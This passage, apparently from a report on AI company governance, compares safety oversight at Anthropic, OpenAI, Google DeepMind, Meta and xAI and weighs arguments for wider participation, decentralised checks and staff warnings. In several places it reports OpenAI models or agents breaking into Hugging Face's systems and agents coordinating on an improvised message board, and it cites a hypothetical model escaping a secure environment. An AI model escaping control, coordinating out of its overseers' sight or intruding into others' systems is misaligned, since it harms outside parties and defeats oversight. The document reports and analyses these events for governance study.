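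The 2024 version of the policy required the board to consult the trust before approving changes to it. If Anthropic followed the same procedure in February 2026, the trustees had a chance to comment before the company dropped its commitment to pause. Their advice is not public, so they may have agreed with the company's reasons or objected and been overruled. Anthropic weakened this promise, its most important, before the trust's appointees became a majority of the board. It gave the trust a new right to request reviews in the same month they became a majority, but nothing public shows that the new majority was the reason for that right.

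The decision to restrict Claude Mythos Preview is better documented, at least as a company decision. The model was unusually good at cybersecurity work, including work useful to attackers, and Anthropic offered it through a limited access programme instead of releasing it to everyone. According to Reuters, Anthropic cites the programme in its prospectus as an example of restricting new capabilities for safety reasons.

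The trustees' part in that decision is less certain. They reportedly advised a limited release, which fits Kahn's description of them as advising leaders on major decisions about AI's risks. But a report of private advice is much weaker evidence than Kolter's sworn testimony about delays at OpenAI. Even if the trustees gave this advice, it may not have changed the decision, because Anthropic's executives may have already favoured a limited release.

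Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was also partly about safety. The company wanted assurances that the US military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. But on September 25 a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one.

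Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, The Next Web reported in October. The ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. The majority had accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. If other customers come to agree, Anthropic could lose business by having any body with the power to restrict a model after its sale.

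Neither the board nor the trust has a publicly known role in this dispute, though the directors may well have discussed it, given how much was at stake. The dispute is fairly good evidence that Anthropic will sometimes accept a large commercial cost for its principles, but it is weak evidence about the trust, because management was already on the cautious side. The trust would matter most if the founders wanted to go ahead with something the trustees thought was too dangerous, and no such case is publicly known.

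### Is choosing directors enough?

Anthropic argues that the trust can influence directors without dramatic interventions. Directors who know that the trustees can replace them should take the public's interests more seriously from the start, just as directors of an ordinary company think about stockholders without waiting for a vote. Morley and colleagues add that Anthropic can lead on safety only if it also leads in technology and sales. On this view, a trust that could block any product might weaken the company its trustees want to succeed.

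This argument works best for slow decisions, such as how much to spend on safety research or which executives to promote. It is weaker for the extreme events that Anthropic gave as its reason for creating the trust. In an emergency, a director doesn't have time to find out what the trustees think, and the trustees may not know about it.

Critics also doubt whether anyone in the structure would recognise a conflict between profit and public benefit. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University (not the former director) told the Associated Press that people in Silicon Valley's "echo chambers" sincerely believe their work is good for humanity, and may not ask how to measure whether it is. She also expects competition, including from Chinese models with fewer restrictions, to tempt American companies to loosen their own restrictions.

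The prospectus partly supports her view. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's business plan relies on using AI to build better AI, and the company warns that it will lose to its rivals if it fails. Anthropic will accept outside evaluators on its own, but wants any slowdown to cover the whole industry. Mowshowitz also thinks that the filing understates both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety. But a prospectus is written for investors, so it may not be the best guide to what the founders would do in a crisis.

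The founders have a reasonable case for keeping control. They left OpenAI in 2020 and have stayed together since, and investors with a majority of votes might push for faster releases. In the prospectus, the company calls them "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission" and praises its own "low-ego" culture. This is close to Greenleaf's idea of leaders who serve, but the description comes from the founders' own company. Frazier calls the selection of trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals", and the Class F share is also a gamble on character.

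Gadinis is more hopeful about the pressure for openness that comes with a listing. A public company has to answer questions from investors and regulators, and he thinks this could do as much as the special share classes. The prospectus has already revealed more about who controls Anthropic than the company had published in the previous three years. However, financial disclosure rules won't necessarily require Anthropic to disclose what the trustees advised about a model.

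### Money, suppliers and the founders' departure

Special shares protect Anthropic from its stockholders, but the company still has to pay its bills. Zinner counts roughly $900 billion of long-term commitments, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure, with about $70.7 billion due in the year after September 30, 2026. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was $16.8 billion, according to Mowshowitz, so a full year at that rate would bring in about $67 billion. With the cash from the listing, Anthropic could easily afford to delay a model for a few months, but a delay of several years would be much harder because the company has ordered its computing power on the assumption that sales will grow.

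Some suppliers are also lenders and stockholders. Amazon and Google held about 14.6% and 13.4% of Anthropic after the sale, all in non-voting Class N shares. But suppliers' contracts give them other rights, such as over when Anthropic can draw on promised financing and what happens if it misses a rent payment. These rights create a source of influence that the trust can't override with its votes, though Zinner notes that they don't show that any supplier has used them to pressure the company.

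The balance between the founders and the trust will eventually change when the Class F share lapses, which happens once the number of founders in the arrangement, out of the original seven, has stayed below three for 90 days. Only ordinary stockholders would then have the general vote, while the trust's share has no expiry date. The board would also divide into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, so that a hostile buyer couldn't replace all the directors at once.

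Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from that point. The filing also allows for the Class T share ending up with someone who has no commitment to the mission. Directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions, but there might be no independent trustees left to choose the directors.

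## Companies without a separate safety body: Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have no separate body with a safety mandate, such as Anthropic's trust or the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee. Their executives decide whether to release a model. Each is part of a listed company whose founders have held most of the votes. Comparing these three with OpenAI and Anthropic is the obvious way to look for an effect of special governance structures. DeepMind is especially useful in this comparison because its founders wanted such a structure and failed to get it.

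### DeepMind's bid for independence

When Google bought the London start-up DeepMind in January 2014, for a reported £400 million, DeepMind's founders made an ethics board a condition of the sale. Google never published a list of the board's members. According to Walter Isaacson's biography of Elon Musk, who had invested in DeepMind, Musk hosted the board's first meeting at SpaceX and concluded that the board was worthless. He co-founded OpenAI in 2015, partly because he did not trust Google with advanced AI.

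The founders then spent years negotiating for more autonomy. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that one of their ideas was a legal structure used by nonprofit groups, because they thought no single company should control AI as powerful as they hoped to build. In April 2021, Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, told staff that the talks had ended without a deal. An ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's work instead. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI lab, and the combined unit builds Google's commercial Gemini models.

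Google's refusal was understandable, since it owned DeepMind and had covered its losses of hundreds of millions of pounds a year. The founders' best chance to secure independence was before the sale, when Google still needed their agreement. OpenAI and Anthropic set up their structures while their founders still controlled the companies, and investors had to accept the terms or stay out.

Google also tried an outside body, the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, which it announced on March 26, 2019. The council's eight experts would meet four times that year to discuss problems such as facial recognition. Google dissolved the council nine days later, before it had met, after thousands of employees objected to one member's views on transgender rights and immigration. Google said the council "can't function as we wanted".

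The council could only give advice, so it could not have stopped a release even if it had survived. Its abolition shows how easily such a body can disappear when it exists only because management wants it. Google could abolish the council without anyone else's consent, whereas Anthropic's founders could not abolish that company's trust alone.

### Who has the last word at Google

Google's current rules are in its Frontier Safety Framework, which it last updated in April 2026. Google promises to release a model externally only after "the appropriate governance function" finds the remaining risk acceptable. If the model has reached one of the framework's critical capability levels, this review must include a safety case, a structured argument that the model is safe enough.

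Google does not say which body serves as the governance function. An earlier version of the framework gave examples of bodies that might approve a response to a dangerous capability, including DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust & Compliance Council. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly assessment of AI companies by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, found no executive risk officer, audit function or board-level risk committee in the framework. According to the index, it is also unclear which internal body could halt a release independently of executives.

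Hassabis reports to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and its parent company, Alphabet. Alphabet's board can dismiss Pichai, and Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, have long held a narrow majority of the votes that elect the board. Pichai, the board or the founders could therefore overrule an internal council, at least indirectly.

Google's executives have nevertheless held back at least one product partly on safety grounds. Google researchers had built a capable chatbot well before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but executives refused to release it, citing concerns about safety, fairness and quality. Two months after ChatGPT appeared, The New York Times reported that Google planned to "recalibrate" the level of risk it would accept. Google opened its own chatbot, Bard, to the public in March 2023.

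Before ChatGPT, Google, an ordinary company, was more cautious than OpenAI, whose nonprofit board had a duty to humanity. Google could wait because its search business was very profitable, and it had more to lose from an embarrassing product. Once a competitor threatened that business, the executives who had chosen to wait had a strong reason to release a chatbot, and nobody else was responsible for checking whether it was ready.

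### Meta and Mark Zuckerberg's votes

In 2025 Meta had roughly 2.2 billion Class A shares with one vote each and 340 million Class B shares with ten votes each. Mark Zuckerberg, its founder, chief executive and chair, controlled nearly all of Class B. This gave him about 61% of the votes with only about 13% of the shares. With that majority, he can elect the whole board.

Under Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, published in April 2026, research and product teams review a model's remaining risk. The chief AI officer or the director of alignment and risk then decides whether to ask for more tests, require further safeguards or approve the model. Meta can't release a model without the chief AI officer's approval. When Meta created the post of chief AI officer in 2025, it also put that officer in charge of the lab that builds its models, so the main safety decision fell to an executive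 whose success also depended on releasing models.

The board oversees compliance, but the framework gives it no stated power over releases. Meta's Oversight Board, an outside body that rules on what users may post, has no say in releases either. Zuckerberg is both executives' boss and can overrule them, and the directors who might object depend on his votes.

Mark Zuckerberg's control of Meta could also help safety. He could delay a dangerous model for a year, and investors who wanted it sooner could not overrule him. He has spent tens of billions of dollars on virtual reality despite their complaints. Anthropic's founders make much the same argument for keeping most of their company's general votes. But Anthropic's trust can replace some directors if the founders turn out to be wrong, and Meta has no comparable body.

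Meta has promised to publish a preparedness report for each major release, including its reasons for going ahead. This should make approvals easier to examine. But reports tied to releases will reveal little about models that Meta delayed or abandoned, so outsiders may never learn whether either executive has refused to approve one.

### How xAI became part of SpaceX

Musk's company xAI briefly had a public purpose in its charter. It began in Nevada in March 2023 as an ordinary company and a month later became a benefit corporation, Nevada's version of a PBC. Its stated purpose was to have "a material positive impact on society and the environment". In May 2024 it gave up this status without announcing it. According to the Future of Life Institute, xAI continued to call itself a benefit corporation in court while suing OpenAI, most recently in May 2025. The change became public in August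 2025.

This was embarrassing for Musk because the lawsuit accused OpenAI of abandoning its mission. It also shows that benefit corporation status gives little protection against a controlling founder who changes his mind, since a company's owners can vote to end the status.

xAI bought Musk's social network X in March 2025, and his rocket company SpaceX bought xAI on February 2, 2026, in a share swap that valued xAI at $250 billion. TaxProf Blog's *What the xAI acquisition means for a SpaceX IPO* (2026) notes that the companies did not consult all their investors or obtain a fairness opinion, an investment bank's judgement that the price is fair. Because Musk controlled both SpaceX and xAI, he could change who owned a frontier AI developer without persuading anyone independent that this was wise.

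SpaceX listed its shares on Nasdaq later in 2026. The company expected Musk to hold about 82.4% of the votes after the listing, according to its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Holders of its Class B shares, which carry ten votes each, also elect most of the board. Musk is chief executive and chair, and only a vote of Class B holders can remove him from those posts, according to Gujarat Samachar's *SpaceX IPO filing says only Elon Musk can remove Elon Musk* (2026), which cites Reuters.

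Ordinary shareholders have little influence at SpaceX. The company's *Form 10-Q* (2026) lists about 8.2 billion Class A shares and 5.3 billion Class B shares as of mid-October. Class B was 39% of the shares but carried 87% of the votes, which left all the Class A holders together with 13%.

xAI is now a large part of SpaceX. Trade press calls it SpaceXAI, as in SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026), while The Information's *Elon Musk’s AI Group Guts Grok Video Generation Team* uses the name SpaceX Super Intelligence group. SpaceX's AI revenue reached $7.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and overtook that of its satellite internet service, Starlink, according to Gerut (2026), in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*. Part of this growth came from leasing computing power.

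Investors' concerns about the arrangement have been mostly financial. Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* reports a complaint from SOC Investment Group, which advises union-affiliated pension funds and owns no SpaceX stock. The group thought staff departures around the acquisition should have led SpaceX to examine whether xAI's assets had lost value. Departures can also weaken safety work, particularly at a company with no separate safety body to notice the problem.

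xAI's risk management framework, from August 2025, does not name anyone who decides on a release. The company allows itself to release a model with a worrying test result if it expects the benefits to outweigh the risk. Its record is also poor. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, point out that xAI released its model Grok 4 without a model card, the usual summary of a model's tests, despite having committed to share evaluation results. The final framework, published a month later, left out specific capability thresholds that had appeared in a draft. Grok 4 had exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattack skills.

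The clearest case of xAI restricting a model came in January 2026, when it limited Grok's ability to edit pictures of real people. xAI acted after users had produced sexualised images of women and children and governments in several countries had intervened.

### Two ways of scoring governance

Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI scored the safety frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each criterion from 0% to 100%, giving firm commitments more credit than phrases such as "may consider". Governance is one of four equally weighted parts and covers who makes decisions, who can challenge them, audits, board oversight, risk culture and transparency.

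The Future of Life Institute uses a wider range of evidence. Its July 2026 edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas, drawing on public documents, news reports and a survey of the companies, which xAI did not answer. Seven experts grade the companies from A to F, deciding for themselves how to weight the indicators, and the institute averages their grades. The governance grade is based on four indicators, one for the company's structure and three for how it treats whistleblowers.

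The table gives the five companies' results. The overall index score runs from 0 to 4.3. The whistleblowing score, out of 10, rates the quality of each company's policy.

| Company | SaferAI governance score | Index governance grade | Whistleblowing policy | Overall index score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | B | 5.7 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 35% | C | 5.4 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | C− | 5.6 | 2.01 |
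| Meta | 15% | D+ | 4.7 | 1.32 |
| xAI | 16% | F | 1.0 | 0.65 |

Anthropic and OpenAI lead in both governance columns, but this result is partly circular. Stelling and colleagues gave OpenAI 90% on one criterion for its Safety and Security Committee and Anthropic 75% on another for its Long-Term Benefit Trust. The index also counts company structure towards its governance grade. A company with a separate safety body will therefore tend to score better even if that body never changes a decision.

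Scores that exclude structure are more informative. Google's whistleblowing policy rates slightly higher than OpenAI's, although Google has not published its policy and described it to the institute in the survey. Google DeepMind matches OpenAI's index grades for risk assessment, current harms and information sharing. Its grades are one step lower for safety frameworks and existential safety, which covers plans for keeping control of much more capable AI.

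Overall, OpenAI leads Google DeepMind by 0.27 points, while Google DeepMind leads xAI by 1.36, about five times as much. A separate safety body cannot explain the larger gap, because neither Google DeepMind nor xAI has one.

### What the scores can show

With only five companies, luck is hard to rule out. There are ten ways to choose two companies from five, so if structure had no connection with the overall scores, the two companies with special bodies would still take the top two places one time in ten.

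Published text is also an unreliable guide to practice. In its framework, xAI promises to protect whistleblowers, and Stelling and colleagues gave it 75% on that criterion. They acknowledge that they measure whether a commitment exists, not whether it is good or whether the company keeps it. The institute looked at the details of the policy and scored it 1.0 out of 10. This may help explain why xAI scores above Google DeepMind in SaferAI's governance column and far below it in the index.

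Some of their scores are also out of date. They are based on Anthropic's policy from May 2025, before the company dropped its commitment to pause, and on Meta's framework from before it named the executives who approve releases.

A conventional company can still write strong rules. The South Korean internet company Naver gives its board or risk management committee the final decision on risks, and it scored 90% for board oversight, the same as OpenAI. G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, scored 38% for governance overall, higher than OpenAI, although SaferAI helped write its framework. Neither company is among the leading developers, so these promises may have required them to give up little.

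The founders' beliefs could explain much of the pattern. People who worry about AI are more likely to create a trust and to pay for safety research and careful testing. DeepMind fits fairly well, since its founders worried about AI and its scores are close to OpenAI's even though Google refused them independence. xAI is harder to explain, because Musk has warned about AI for more than a decade. Concern about the risks may matter little if the person who has it is in a hurry and nobody can overrule him.

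Competition seems to have affected companies with and without special structures in similar ways. The institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned earlier pledges to pause if their models became too dangerous. Anthropic's trust and OpenAI's foundation did not prevent this, and may have agreed with it. The chair of OpenAI's committee testified that it has delayed models, but neither comparison has a criterion for such delays. Google, Meta and xAI may have delayed models too, but they have no such committee whose chair could testify about it.

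## Arguments for wider participation and decentralised oversight, and the objections

Almost everyone with formal power over safety decisions at these five companies is an executive, a director, a trustee or a large shareholder, and the public chooses none of them. People who want to change this often talk about "democratising AI". AI companies also use the phrase, but they usually mean something else by it.

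Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023), in *Democratising AI*, separate four meanings. The table applies them to Larch, the invented company from earlier sections.

| Meaning | What Larch might do | Who decides whether to release its next model |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Offer its model cheaply to everyone | Larch |
| Development | Publish the model's weights, the numbers that let others run and modify it | Larch |
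| Profits | Pay part of its profits into a public fund | Larch |
| Governance | Let a citizens' panel set limits on releases | Larch, within the panel's limits |

Only the last of these changes who makes the decision, and it can conflict with the others, because the public may want less access to a model. Seger and colleagues give the example of AI tools for drug discovery, which few people would benefit from using directly but which anyone with access could use to search for new chemical weapons. They conclude that wider access is good only if the people it affects would want it. Sam Altman has written that he wants access to AGI, its benefits and its governance to be widely shared. OpenAI has gone much further on access than on governance, since anyone can use ChatGPT for free but the public has no vote on its models.

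### A say for the people affected

One argument for democratic governance is that people should have a say in decisions that shape their lives, even if the decisions turn out no better. Wielinga and Buijsman (2024), in *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*, base this argument on the work of the political philosopher Iris Marion Young, who held that people are dominated when others can set the conditions of their actions and they have no comparable influence in return. Search engines and social media feeds shape what millions of people read and do, and most people can't easily avoid them. Users have no control over the companies that control these systems, so they are under a form of domination until they gain some control in return. *The Right to AI* (2025) similarly treats AI as infrastructure and compares public involvement in it to residents' involvement in building a city.

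The argument for wider participation is strongest for people who are affected by an AI model without using it, such as victims of a cyberattack carried out with one. Unlike ChatGPT users, they cannot switch to a competitor.

In *Against “Democratizing AI”*, the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich (2022) argues against having more people take part in more decisions about AI. He argues that wider participation duplicates the work of existing institutions and does not meet a real need for legitimacy. In his view, AI has its effects through institutions that already hold the relevant power. Participation also takes time and money, which the most marginalised people lack, so it can create new injustices. The public may overlook moral problems of its own, and a vote won't necessarily cure the injustices that prompt calls for participation, such as discriminatory hiring software. He would rather democratise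 the government agencies that carry out collective decisions.

Wielinga and Buijsman reply that laws always leave gaps. If a legislature requires watermarks on AI-generated text, that does not mean voters have agreed that companies may replace translators with AI. Noorman and Swierstra, in *Democratizing AI from a Sociotechnical Perspective*, add that AI influences democratic processes themselves, so outside democratic control is not enough. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) calls it "simply delusional" to expect today's democratic institutions to restrain AI companies. But if that is true, it also counts against citizens' panels, because a company could ignore a panel unless a state enforced the panel's decisions.

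OpenAI's restructuring supports Himmelreich. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, both elected officials, secured the rule that directors must ignore stockholders' interests in safety decisions, while no AI company has reported a public consultation that changed who can stop a release. However, people in India or Nigeria who use the same models can't vote for either attorney general. Seger and colleagues point out that existing democratic structures work only for decisions within a democracy's borders, whereas an international panel could include people from anywhere. Himmelreich's alternative is therefore much better for people in the companies' home states than for everyone else.

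The dispute continues. In *Don’t Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) describe eight common sceptical arguments about democratising AI as misconceptions, but accept that it may have drawbacks.

### What outsiders notice

Participation might also improve decisions. Developers know their model well, but not every workplace or community that will use it. People in those places notice harms that the developers miss, and a company that consults them early can fix the problems before release. *Co-Producing AI* (Mushkani, Berard and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in fields such as logistics, agriculture and medicine in which frontline users helped uncover risks that developers might not have seen.

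Mushkani and colleagues go further and want affected communities to have a veto. Their evidence for this is thin because it comes from four workshops in Montréal with 20 researchers, industry practitioners and advocates, who are not typical of the people AI affects. One participant said monthly meetings would be possible only if the budget covered childcare and travel. This supports Himmelreich's point about cost, but also suggests that paying people to take part would help.

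Another version of the argument relies on panels of randomly chosen citizens. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* describes the view that a large, diverse panel can pool its members' knowledge to reach better solutions, without the polarisation of ordinary politics.

Outsiders can notice a serious problem first, as Hugging Face did when OpenAI's models broke into its systems. But Hugging Face is an AI company with its own security staff, so the case supports involving outside experts more than involving the general public.

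The main difficulty with applying this argument to catastrophic risks is that nobody has everyday experience of them. A nurse can see that a diagnostic tool is failing her patients, but judging whether a model could help someone cause a pandemic takes training in biology, and publishing the test results could help an attacker. Some decisions also can't wait for a panel to meet. Dean Ball, a policy researcher whose proposal appears below, objects to letting courts write AI safety standards partly because "every month matters" in the competition with China.

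Supporters of participation can answer that a release decision is only partly technical. Specialists can assess whether a model would help someone make a weapon, but how much of that risk to accept in return for, say, better medicines is a value judgement. Seger and colleagues list acceptable risk among the questions on which people with different values will disagree. A citizens' panel could set a limit on risk in advance with expert advice, and specialists could then apply it quickly and in secret.

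This is a sensible division of labour, but it depends on being able to measure the risk. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) says it is "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know. If Larch's experts can't tell a risk of 1 in 1,000 from a risk of 1 in 100,000, the panel's limit will leave most of the decision to them.

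### Why several checks can fail together

The argument for decentralised oversight is that every overseer makes mistakes, but overseers with different information and incentives should make different ones. A dangerous problem is therefore less likely to get past all of them.

Suppose Larch's safety team, its board committee and an outside evaluator each miss 20% of serious problems. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that a serious problem gets past all three is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or 8 in 1,000.

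Now suppose all three overseers rely on a company report that leaves out 150 of the 1,000 problems. Each overseer misses those 150 and another 50 of the remaining 850, so each still misses 200, or 20%. At least one of them will almost always catch any given problem that is in the report, so together they miss about 150, or 15%. The table shows the effect of adding more overseers.

| Number of checks | All miss the problem, independent checks | All miss the problem, shared report |
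|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 15.3% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 15.0% |
| 4 | 0.16% | 15.0% |

When the overseers all rely on the same report, adding a fourth achieves almost nothing. Having the outside evaluator run its own tests instead of relying on the report would help much more. Even if it still missed 20% of problems, the original three overseers would then together miss only about 3%.

Oversight of AI companies today is probably closer to the shared report. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), claims about AI safety rely entirely on evaluations that companies produce themselves or on assessors that companies select. Stan (2026), in *California is deciding who may verify AI*, reports that METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI and a model from the same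 family as those in the attack. METR may well have reached the right conclusions, but a blind spot in that family of models could have affected the investigation too, and OpenAI could refuse to provide credits for the next one.

Some of the same people also have ties to several organisations. Paul Christiano has served on both Anthropic's trust and OpenAI's safety committee, and METR began at his Alignment Research Center. The field is small, and experts who trained together may share assumptions even when they have no financial conflict, though these ties don't show that any of them is biased.

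More checks can also make people careless. The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in 2004 that adding guards at nuclear sites could reduce security, partly because each guard might rely on the others. Larch's board committee could similarly approve a model without careful review because it expects the outside evaluator to catch any problem.

Another drawback is false alarms. If each of Larch's three overseers can stop a release, and each wrongly objects to 10% of safe models, together they will block about 27% of safe models, assuming their mistakes are independent. Requiring two of the three to agree would cut this share to 2.8%, but it would let through 10.4% of serious problems instead of 0.8%. The right rule depends on how much worse a disaster would be than a delay. For a model that might help cause a pandemic, letting any one overseer stop the release looks worth the extra delays.

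### Rules for a billion users

Larch could have three excellent, independent overseers and still hold a lot of power over people who never agreed to it. The argument against concentrated power is that a few companies should not set the rules for systems that a billion people use. Seger and colleagues stress the danger of a bad decision, because competition pushes companies to hurry and one company's mistake can harm people everywhere. They compare this with the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, which they blame largely on cost-cutting by BP. An essay from Publix, a Berlin centre for journalism, concedes that democratic institutions are highly imperfect but argues that control by corporate boards and "tech elites" is worse.

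Some critics doubt that anyone can spread this power. *AI Narrative Breakdown* (2026) calls the democratisation of large AI models "illusory" because they take so much expertise, organisation and energy to build. It compares them to nuclear power, which only powerful central bodies can run. But the comparison also partly supports wider participation, since people who can't build a reactor can still have a say in the rules through the public regulator that licenses its operators.

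Publishing a model's weights is a more direct way to spread power. Emad Mostaque, then chief executive of Stability AI, defended his company's open releases by objecting to "a centralised, unelected entity" controlling such powerful technology. But an open release mostly democratises use and development. Stability AI was also unelected, and it alone decided to publish models that it could not take back.

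Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, makes a similar point about computing power in the AI Now Institute's *Reframing Impact* (2026). A country with its own servers and chips gains very little power if Silicon Valley or Beijing still controls the model and its values, a situation Tang calls "a form of digital colonialism".

### Many centres of authority

A single national regulator could take power away from the companies, but it would then hold a lot of power itself. Elinor Ostrom, who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, studied an alternative called polycentric governance, in which several decision-making centres at different levels act independently under some common rules and adjust to one another.

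In the 1970s Ostrom and her colleagues compared police departments in American cities and suburbs. In similar neighbourhoods, small departments generally served residents at least as well as large ones, although larger organisations were useful for specialised work such as crime laboratories. Her later research on fisheries, forests and irrigation found that local users could often manage a shared resource themselves. They did better where they could monitor one another and change the rules, and where higher authorities respected their right to organise.

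A polycentric system for AI might include company boards, state attorneys general, national testing institutes and outside evaluators, each with some power of its own. If one failed to act, another could, and each could learn from the others' mistakes.

The analogy with fisheries has limits. Fishers who set their catch too high can see the stock shrinking and lower the limit next season, but an AI catastrophe might leave no chance to correct the rules. Fishers also live with the damage they do to their own fishery, while an AI company can impose most of the harm on strangers and move to wherever the rules are weakest. Polycentric oversight of AI would therefore need some minimum rules that no company could escape by choosing a different overseer.

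### Competing private regulators

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, published in April of that year, proposes a system with several regulators that would compete for customers. It would work as follows:

1. A legislature creates a public commission, which licenses private bodies that have technical expertise and are independent of the industry.
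2. A developer can choose one of these bodies, which checks it against published safety standards and audits it every year.
3. A certified developer gets protection from tort claims, meaning lawsuits for compensation, over harm that users cause by misusing its models. It loses this protection if it behaves recklessly or deceitfully, or if the private body finds that it broke the standards.
4. The commission regularly reviews the private bodies and can revoke the licence of one that has been negligent.

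The protection would not cover a company's own use of its models. Ball's example is a model that escapes from a secure environment inside the company and harms outsiders, so OpenAI would still have been liable for the Hugging Face incident.

Ball thinks competing bodies could try different methods, including using AI to monitor AI, and that competition would stop the rules from becoming steadily more complex. One objection is that developers would choose the most lenient body. Ball replies that revoking a body's licence would remove the protection from every company it had certified. A careful developer would therefore avoid a lax body, because another customer's disaster could lose the body its licence and expose the developer to lawsuits.

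This works only if the threatened loss is large and likely enough. Suppose a lenient body saves Larch $30 million a year, and losing legal protection would cost Larch $1 billion. Larch should avoid that body only if choosing it adds more than three percentage points to the yearly chance of losing protection. The commission may also hesitate to revoke the licence of a body that certifies most of the industry. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to many securities that later failed.

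Ball also admits that the private bodies would need staff from the AI industry, some of whom might own shares in the companies they check. He suggests making them sell those shares, or limiting the proportion of staff with industry experience. His plan would decentralise oversight but do little to widen participation, because the public would influence it through the officials who appoint the commission. Himmelreich might consider this limited public role an advantage.

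California has adopted part of this approach. On September 9, 2026, its governor signed SB 813, which sets criteria for designating independent organisations to verify AI systems, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). OpenAI supported the law, while the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, feared a patchwork of conflicting rules. In Massachusetts, the state Senate has passed a stronger provision that would require independent testing of the most capable models for catastrophic risk. The House version leaves it out, and the two chambers have until January 5 to agree, according to Mendelsohn's *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (2026).

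### Participation without power

Some researchers who want more participation also criticise it sharply. *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (Mona Sloane and co-authors, 2022) criticises "participation-washing", in which organisations involve people to make a project look fair or to get free work from them. *Power to the People?* (Abeba Birhane and co-authors, 2022) warns that participation can make an unfair arrangement seem legitimate, as when colonial rulers took over local systems of authority.

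In a 2019 experiment by Min Kyung Lee and co-authors, groups of people received an algorithm's proposal for dividing goods among them, and could discuss and change it. About 80% of the groups changed nothing, but participants still considered the algorithm fairer after having this control. Wielinga and Buijsman take this as evidence that people value being heard, though they accept that participants may simply have found that the division was already good. A company could more cynically conclude that consulting people improves its reputation even if nothing changes as a result, and might be tempted to consult them for that reason.

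Wielinga and Buijsman suggest recording what participants say so that others can check whether it had any effect. Larch could also commit in advance to what it will do if a panel votes against a release. If Larch has already announced the launch date, the panel is probably there for show.

Birhane and co-authors describe a community that kept control of its data. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, collected recordings of Māori speakers to build speech recognition tools and refused to hand them over to technology companies. It could refuse because it held data the companies wanted. Members of the public on an AI company's panel rarely have anything comparable to withhold, but the company's engineers can withhold their work.

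## Staff as a check on safety decisions

Larch cannot train or test a model if its engineers stop working, and some of them will know about a fault long before any director does. In late May 2026, an internal team at OpenAI saw AI agents using an improvised message board, more than a month before agents broke into Hugging Face. Replacing experienced researchers is also slow and expensive, so executives have good reason to listen to them.

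But these researchers usually earn part of their pay in shares. Suppose an engineer at Larch has $2 million of shares and would forfeit three-quarters of them if she left this year. She thinks the next model needs three more months of testing, and expects the delay to lower the share price by 5%, which would cost her $100,000. If she objects so loudly that Larch fires her, she loses $1.5 million. Her shares therefore give her a much stronger reason to keep quiet than to want a quick release.

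### Two emails before the breach

Staff usually raise a concern with their managers first, and the managers can reject it. Months before the Hugging Face breach, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives to warn that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move quickly so the models could be released on time, according to a New York Times report reprinted in The Straits Times as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) quotes a passage in which the employees say OpenAI added no security measures in response.

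The two employees had found the right weakness. In a replay, the monitoring that OpenAI added later flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*. The employees look a little more perceptive in hindsight than they should, because newspapers don't report warnings that turn out to be groundless. Still, the executives reportedly responded about the schedule and did not dispute the problem.

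OpenAI's spokesperson said that the company takes all safety concerns seriously, has internal channels for reporting them and has slowed some of its research, according to *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the Times report. The summary also reports that employees think Greg Brockman and the chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, make most of the daily security decisions, with little involvement from Altman. If those two reject a warning, an employee has to take it to the chief executive, the board or someone outside the company.

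### Google and Project Maven

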